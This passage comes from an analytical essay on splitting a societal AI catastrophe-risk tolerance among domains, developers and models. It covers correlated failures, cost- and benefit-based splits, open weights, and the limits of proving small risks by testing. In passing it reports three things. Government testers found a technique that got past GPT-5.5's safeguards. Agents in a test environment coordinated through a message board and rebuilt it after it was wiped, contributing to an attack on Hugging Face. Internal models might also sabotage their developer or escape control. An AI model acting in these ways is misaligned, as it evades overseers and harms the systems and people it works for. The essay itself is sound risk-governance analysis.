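Companies share a misuse failure when a technique that gets past one company's safeguards also works on another's. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a technique that generally got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem, though AISI could not verify the final version. The finding shows that one technique can defeat many of a model's refusals at once, but not that it would work on other companies' models.

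In the earlier example, five models each have safeguards that stop an attacker 90% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, the attacker has a 41% chance of getting past at least one. If such techniques carry over, so that each works on all five models or none, the chance is only 10%. But withdrawing one model would then do nothing to stop the attacker.

### Several failures in one year

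Suppose a society tolerates an average of one catastrophe in 1,000 years and divides this risk equally among forty models, allowing each a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Equal division keeps expected harm within the limit even if the models fail together, but it doesn't control the chance of several failures at once.

If the models fail independently, the yearly chance of two or more failures is about 1 in 2 million. But if a tenth of each model's risk comes from a cause that makes all forty fail together, as in the beta-factor model used for reactors, such a joint failure happens once in 400,000 years. Suppose each model's failure kills 1,000 people. A regulator following the Dutch line, which requires an event forty times as deadly to be 1,600 times rarer, would allow 40,000 deaths only once in 1.6 million years. The forty models would cause that many deaths four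 times as often as allowed, even though each stayed within its share of the risk and the average toll was still one death a year.

Even the result for expected harm depends on two conditions. First, each model's estimate has to include the shared causes. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and if the four developers had estimated their own risks in the spring, they would probably all have left it out. Those errors would have accumulated instead of cancelling out. Second, the total harm has to equal the sum of the separate harms. If agents can do more together than separately, as at Hugging Face, a share based on isolated copies allows too much risk.

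### One repair for everyone

A shared cause can also be easier to remove than many separate ones. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its test records and stopped its cyber tests, and by 24 July it had identified its first three incidents. It notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tests. One company's search thus led to a fix that protected four companies, whereas unrelated faults at each company would have had to be found separately.

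In the forty-model example, removing the shared cause would cut each model's risk by only a tenth, but it would almost eliminate the chance that all forty fail together. As with reactors, making the separate failures rarer would not reduce that chance.

Developers could instead use different contractors for their tests. If four developers each did so, each contractor might have an independent 1 in 100 chance of such a fault each year. All four developers would then be exposed in the same year about once in 100 million years, compared with once in 100 years if they shared a contractor. But the yearly chance that at least one developer was exposed would rise from 1% to 3.9%, and there would be four test environments to inspect and repair.

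A single repair also works only if someone finds and understands the fault. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July did not understand the board's significance. OpenAI rebuilt the package software, which wiped the board, but agents set up a new one on 8 July, the day the rebuilt software was in place.

Closing a connection doesn't change how the models behave, either. Each developer has to retrain its own models, and a 30% rate of severe harm in Anthropic's simulation is still high. Irregular is preparing a white paper on how to contain models during cyber tests, and OpenAI plans to contribute. If the whole industry adopts the same methods, every developer will share any mistakes in them.

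## A worked division of one AI tolerance among domains, developers and models

Suppose a society will tolerate a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that AI causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. Both numbers are invented, and no AI company has published a comparable figure. For instance, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), xAI gives a severity for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but no probability, and does not state a risk tolerance for loss of control.

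The total may be far below the risk people already face. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose combined estimates gave each of 24 AI risks a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if companies and governments adopt cost-effective safeguards. That is about 1% a year for each risk, or ten times the total here for all risks. The comparison is rough, since a catastrophe in that survey need not mean 1,000 deaths. But if the experts are roughly right, dividing 1 in 1,000 mostly means deciding who must reduce risk, and by how much.

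### The equal split

The regulator starts with 1,000 chances per million, holds back a fifth for unknown risks, estimation errors and newcomers, and divides the rest equally.

| What the share covers | Yearly chance, in a million |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 |
| Everything after the reserve | 800 |
| One of three domains | 267 |
| One of eight developers, in one domain | 33 |
| One of that developer's five models, in one domain | 6.7 |

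Each model may therefore have a yearly chance of about 7 in a million (1 in 150,000) of causing the event through any one domain. The 120 shares add up to 800 in a million, so the chance of at least one event cannot exceed that, whether or not the failures are independent.

That allowance is small compared with others under discussion. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model and accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If that means one extra chance in 10,000, it is 15 times the model's share, although someone who acquires such a weapon would not necessarily kill 1,000 people with it.

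### Dividing the domains by cost

An equal split ignores how hard each risk is to reduce. Suppose that halving a risk always costs the same, however often a developer has already halved it, and that a halving costs 1 unit for biological risk, 3 for cyber and 4 for autonomy. Bringing a domain from its starting risk *R* down to a share *x* then costs

$$c \times \log_2\left(\frac{R}{x}\right)$$

where *c* is the cost of one halving. Under the equal split, halving any domain's risk removes 133 in a million, but this costs only 1 unit in biology and 4 in autonomy. The regulator can save money by tightening biology and loosening autonomy, and can go on doing so until the next reduction costs the same everywhere. This happens when the shares are proportional to the costs: 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. Biology then gets 100 in a million, cyber 300 and autonomy 400. Halving them would remove 50, 150 and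 200 for 1, 3 and 4 units, which is 50 per unit in every domain.

A domain's starting risk affects these shares only if it is already below that domain's share. If biological risk started at 50 in a million, it would need no reduction, and cyber and autonomy would divide the remaining 750 in the ratio 3 to 4.

If each domain starts at a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe, the equal split costs 41.8 units and the cheapest split costs 40.4, about 3% less. The difference is small because most of the money goes on bringing three large risks down to a few hundred in a million, which either split requires.

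The assumption that every halving of risk costs the same is also doubtful. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports figures from the debugging of a command and control system. The average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 617 time units after about 23,000 units of further testing, but going from 617 to 1,054 took another 45,000. Programmers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures early, and the remaining faults are rarer and harder to find. Fixing AI safeguards may well be similar. If every halving costs twice as much as the one before, and the domains start at the same risk, the cheapest split gives each domain a share proportional to the square root of its cost. Biology then gets 21%, cyber 37% and autonomy 42%, which costs about 7% less than the equal split.

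Cost is also an awkward basis for dividing the tolerance for other reasons. The largest share goes to autonomy, the domain where analysts know least about how harm would happen. If a regulator applied the rule to developers, a company that was bad at safety would get a bigger allowance than one that had learned to reduce risk cheaply.

### Dividing by benefit

Campos and colleagues want developers to consider each capability's expected benefits when they allocate risk. A regulator could do the same for a whole society. If it judged that 30% of the benefit came from capabilities linked to biological risk, 50% from those linked to cyber risk and 20% from autonomous work, the shares would be 240, 400 and 160.

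| Basis for dividing domains | Biological | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Cost, if every halving costs the same | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Cost, if each halving costs twice the last | 4.2 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Benefit | 6 | 10 | 4 |

*Yearly chance allowed for each model, in a million.*

Dividing the tolerance in proportion to total benefit can give a domain more risk than it needs, because some benefits require hardly any. If vetted laboratories could get nearly all the value of a model's biological knowledge, giving everybody access to it would add much danger and little benefit, however valuable the knowledge is. The regulator would need to know how much benefit each domain gains from the last few chances in a million of catastrophe it is allowed, which is harder to estimate than the total benefit.

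### Large and small developers

The eight developers probably differ in size. Suppose one has 40% of all use, two have 15% each, and five have 6% each. A regulator might divide each domain's 267 in proportion to use, since more users generally mean more attempted misuse. Or it might borrow the expected-impact rule from banking and require a developer whose failure would do more damage to fail less often. If damage is proportional to use, this rule makes each developer's allowance inversely proportional to its share of use.

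| Developer | Equal | By use | Equal expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (40% of use) | 6.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| Two middle ones (15% each) | 6.7 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Five small ones (6% each) | 6.7 | 3.2 | 9.0 |

*Yearly chance allowed for each model in each domain, in a million.*

The largest developer's allowance differs sixteenfold between the last two columns. Dividing by use makes sense if a developer's size mainly raises the number of dangerous attempts, and the expected-impact rule makes sense if size mainly raises the damage from one failure. Both effects probably exist, but nobody has measured their relative sizes. For biological weapons, a developer's size may not matter much, because one determined attacker using a small company's model could kill as many people as one using the market leader's.

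### Newcomers and existing firms

A ninth developer with five models would need 100 in a million across the three domains under the equal split, which is half the reserve. A second newcomer would use up the rest, leaving nothing for unknown risks or estimation errors. If the regulator instead redivides the 800 among nine developers, every model's share in each domain falls from 6.7 to 5.9, so each existing developer has to cut its risk by 11% even though it has done nothing new. Under the expected-impact rule, a small newcomer would get a large allowance for its size, and the others would have to cut by 14%.

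Dividing by use is hardest on newcomers, because a company that hasn't launched has no use to count. It is a form of grandfathering, which means basing shares on activity before the limit existed. Governments have argued for decades about whether to divide the world's remaining carbon dioxide emissions this way. Countries with high past emissions benefit from grandfathering, while populous countries with low emissions would do better with equal shares per person. When the EU opened its carbon market in 2005, governments gave existing emitters most of their allowances free, largely in line with past emissions, and reserved some for new entrants.

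One argument for grandfathering is that existing firms have invested and have customers who rely on them, and a sudden cut may disrupt them enough that they fight the whole scheme. But grandfathering rewards the companies that took the most risk before anyone set a limit, and it gives companies that see the limit coming a reason to expand first.

Contraction and convergence, a compromise from climate policy, starts with shares close to current emissions and moves them towards equality by a fixed date. In the example, the largest developer's allowance per model could fall by about 3.7 a year, from 21.3 to 6.7 over four years, while the small developers' allowances rose from 3.2 to 6.7. The total would stay at 800. Every share would have to expire at the end of each year, so a newcomer would also never wait more than a year for the next division.

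Another option is to let companies trade their shares of the tolerance. In theory, when carbon allowances can be traded, their initial division determines who pays for emissions cuts but hardly affects where the cuts happen, because firms that can cut cheaply sell allowances to firms that can't. A new developer could buy a share from an existing one. But carbon markets depend on measuring emissions, and a company that sells 3 chances in a million is selling the difference between two risk estimates. Auctions have the same problem and also favour the richest companies.

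### Open weights, overlaps and internal models

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can copy and run it. Anterola and colleagues note that this can expose the public to more harm than access through the developer's own service, because users can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and build it into autonomous tools. Suppose a hosted model exactly meets its share of 6.7 in a million because its safeguards block nine in ten dangerous attempts. Without them, its risk would be 67 in a million, twice its developer's whole allowance for that domain.

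A developer also can't take back a published model. It can retire a hosted model and reuse the share, but a published model uses its share every year. A company that published one model a year, each at 6.7, would pass its limit of 33 with the sixth. A regulator could count each published model at its risk without safeguards for as long as the model is useful to an attacker. Better models from competitors may make an old one less attractive, which would justify counting it at less, but attackers who want to avoid monitoring may still prefer it. Dividing by use is the least suitable way to divide among developers here, because nobody can count how often people run their own copies.

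Overlap between models makes the equal split stricter than it needs to be. If all forty were perfect substitutes for an attacker, a domain's total would be 6.7 in a million instead of 267, and each model could be allowed the full 267. But if the models failed independently, that allowance would raise the domain's total to nearly 10,700 in a million, or just over 1% a year, more than ten times the tolerance for all domains combined. It is safer to keep the strict shares until someone shows how far attackers can substitute one model for another.

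Abilities also overlap between domains. An agent that breaks into a company's computers without being asked causes harm through both hacking and autonomy. If the developer may choose which domain's share the harm counts against, it will choose the one with more room left. Under the cost-based split, that would usually be autonomy, which has a share of 10 compared with 7.5 for hacking. Counting the harm against both shares double-counts the event, but it removes the reason to argue about labels. With equal shares, the label matters only when one of the two is nearly full.

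Models that a company uses only internally need hardly any of the misuse shares. Anterola and colleagues estimated that internal use was the only way to use the most capable models that clearly kept added cyber harm within an acceptable range. Their calculation doesn't cover the danger that an internal model sabotages its developer or escapes its control, and such a model may have wide access to the company's systems. If an internal research model needed 20 of its developer's 33 in a million for autonomy, the five public models would have to share the remaining 13, or 2.7 each. A limit of 6.7 for every model would forbid the internal one, even if the public models were far below their limits. This is a good reason for the regulator to divide the tolerance only as far as developers and let each company distribute its domain shares among its own models, public and internal.

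### When estimates are wrong by a factor of 100

Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a model's risk is between 0.67 and 67 in a million, with a middle estimate of 6.7. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 18 in a million, or 2.7 times the middle estimate, because the high end raises the average more than the low end lowers it. If all 120 risks had this much uncertainty and a middle estimate at their limit, the expected total would be about 2,100 in a million, more than twice what society agreed to. The reserve of 200 would cover a total only up to a quarter above the sum of the middle estimates.

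If the true risk could be 100 times higher or lower than the middle estimate, the average would be 50 times that estimate and the expected total about 4% a year.

The regulator therefore has to say which number must meet the limit. To keep the average at 6.7 in a million with the narrower range, the middle estimate would have to be 2.5. For the regulator to be 95% sure that the true risk is below 6.7, the middle estimate would have to be 0.67. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a ladder of methods for analysing risk, which the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell published in 1996. At the bottom, analysts only identify the worst case. At the top, they draw a family of risk curves that show both how likely each level of harm is and how confident they are in the estimates. The paper recommends updating such estimates as evaluators observe new behaviour.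 Using a share of a total as a limit requires methods near the top of the ladder, but current capability thresholds mostly rely on those near the bottom.

Even in cyber, the domain with the best data, experts disagree widely. Nine of them gave two rounds of estimates for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the study by Barrett and colleagues described earlier. They disagreed much more about how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage than about how it would change the chance of success. They also disagreed more when the AI could do harder tasks, so the disagreement was widest for the most capable models, which matter most. When language models replaced the experts, the estimated totals were lower and seemed less uncertain. A developer that used such estimates would appear to have more of its share of the tolerance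 left.

Uncertainty this large also makes the choice of split among domains less important. For any one domain, the shares in the first comparison differ by less than a factor of three, too little for an auditor to tell a model that met the equal split from one that met only the cost-based split. The total, and whether the largest developer gets 1.3 or 21.3, deserve more of a regulator's time.

### Could anyone show 7 in a million?

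Checking these limits by observation would take too long. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone with no prior opinion about a system should, after *t* years without a failure, put the chance of one in the next year at 1/(*t* + 1). Bringing that chance down to 6.7 in a million would take about 150,000 years without a failure. Pooling forty models would shorten this to 3,750 years, if all forty were alike and none changed. Even reaching the total of 1 in 1,000 would take 999 years. A single year without a failure would be expected 99.9% of the time if the industry met the total and 99% of the time if it exceeded it tenfold, so it barely helps distinguish the two cases.

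Testing can be faster than waiting, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that one copy of an aircraft system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. They found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can process test inputs quickly. A system that acts once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need 1.3 years of testing.

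An AI model would probably not fit this exception even if serious attackers were rare. If a model faces 1,000 serious misuse attempts a year, each attempt's chance of success must be at most 6.7 in a billion, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 450 million realistic attempts without a success. With ten attempts a year, it takes 4.5 million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 100,000 trials without harm can halve the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate, but only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000 per trial. That threshold is about 20 times too high for ten attempts a year and 2,000 times too high for 1,000.

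Skilled testing provides more evidence per attempt. In Kaur's illustration, one run of a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts. This evidence helps a regulator sort models into safe and unsafe, but it doesn't measure how often a safe model fails.

Testing a dangerous task in steps can make small risk limits seem much easier to verify. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass several milestones in order, with evaluators testing each one from a prepared starting point. With four milestones and ten failures at each, the evaluators can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of finishing within 169 attempts, provided every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same results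 support that limit for only ten attempts.

By their formula, about 69 failures at each milestone, or only 276 tests in all, would lower the limit for those ten attempts to 6.7 in a million. Reaching that limit for 1,000 attempts would take about 8,200 tests per milestone, which a large developer could still run.

The figure of 6.7 in a million depends on two assumptions. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and nothing it learns during a real campaign can make a step easier than it was in the tests. The team calls the second the transport assumption and notes that the tests don't check it. The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents pooled what they had learned, shows how it could fail. If a regulator is only 99% sure that both assumptions hold, the remaining 1% chance that they don't could add far more risk than 6.7 in a million.

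Engineers who certify software have tried to include that kind of doubt in the calculation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) discusses a theory that combines assessors' confidence that a program has no faults with the program's record of running without failure. A similar method could work for an AI model that lacks a dangerous ability. If assessors are 99% sure that the model can't help build a weapon, and would put the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 if they were wrong, the combined risk is 10 in a million. That is close to the target, but both inputs are judgements, and the method stops working once the model clearly has the ability.

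Other shortcuts have similar problems. Two filters that each miss 1 dangerous request in 400 would together miss about 6 in a million if they failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. A developer's track record is not much stronger evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed on eight models out of eight should give it a 90% chance of working on the next.

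Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument nearly two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They deny having set any fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, since this depends on the system and the evidence. Cheaper computing had made huge numbers of tests feasible, but this made doubts about the test setup and the means of judging results more important. They suggest that where a strict requirement can't be demonstrated, society could openly set a looser one for a system's early life and treat it as a political choice about acceptable risk. For AI, that would mean admitting that the real tolerance is higher than 1 in 1,000, at least for a while, which would be more honest than certifying 7 in a million on evidence that can't support it.

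### What a regulator could check instead

The shares can still help set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Suppose that, under a shared risk model, any model above a certain score on a weapons benchmark would carry a risk of 1 in 1,000 without safeguards. Under the equal split, its safeguards could let through at most 0.67% of attempts. Testers can support that figure with 95% confidence if about 450 attempts in a row fail. Under the cost-based split, the limit would be 0.25% for biology and 1% for autonomy, which would take about 1,200 and 300 failed attempts. Tests of this size are feasible, but the attempts need to be as varied and skilled as those of real attackers.

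Setting capability thresholds this way moves the estimate nobody can prove into the risk model. A risk of 1 in 1,000 without safeguards is as hard to check as one of 7 in a million with them. A single risk model for all companies would have the same weakness as the one the Dutch government prescribed for chemical plants. If the model's estimate were ten times too low, the whole industry would exceed its risk limit tenfold while passing every test.

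The regulator can also limit quantities that the division took as given, such as the number of models, which it can count much more accurately than it can estimate their risk. With twenty models instead of forty, each could be allowed a risk of 13.3 in a million. Someone has to decide which models count, and Koessler and colleagues describe training compute as an imperfect measure of risk that works as a first filter because it is easy to measure early. A cap on the number of models would encourage companies to merge several models into one general model, and it would shut out newcomers until another company retired a model. A cap on use, or on who may use the most dangerous abilities, would track risk more closely. For example, a developer that estimated its risk at 10 million users could be required to repeat the estimate before admitting more.

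A periodic audit is the only one of these substitutes that checks the total. An auditor would collect every developer's estimates once a year, or more often given how quickly companies release models, and compare their sum with 800. The monitor that Banerjee and Raju propose for a single AI system would make a similar comparison continually. Campos and colleagues also propose that developers watch for outside signs of trouble, such as criminals using language models more.

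Outside evidence can at least show that the industry has exceeded the total. Suppose one in a hundred serious near misses, such as an attack that fails only at its last step, would have become the 1,000-death event. At a total of 1 in 1,000, there should be about one near miss every ten years. Three in a single year would happen by chance only about once in 6,500 years, so an auditor who saw three could be fairly sure that the industry's risk was above the total, or that far fewer than one in a hundred near misses ends in disaster. Seeing none for a few years would be only weak evidence that the industry was within the total.

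The regulator would also need a rule for dividing the cuts if the audit found too much risk. If it found 1,100 in a million against a limit of 800, every developer could cut its risk by 27%. But if 300 of the 1,100 came from open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, the risk from hosted models would have to fall from 800 to 500, a cut of about 38%, and their developers would have to make up for the risk from models that other companies had released.
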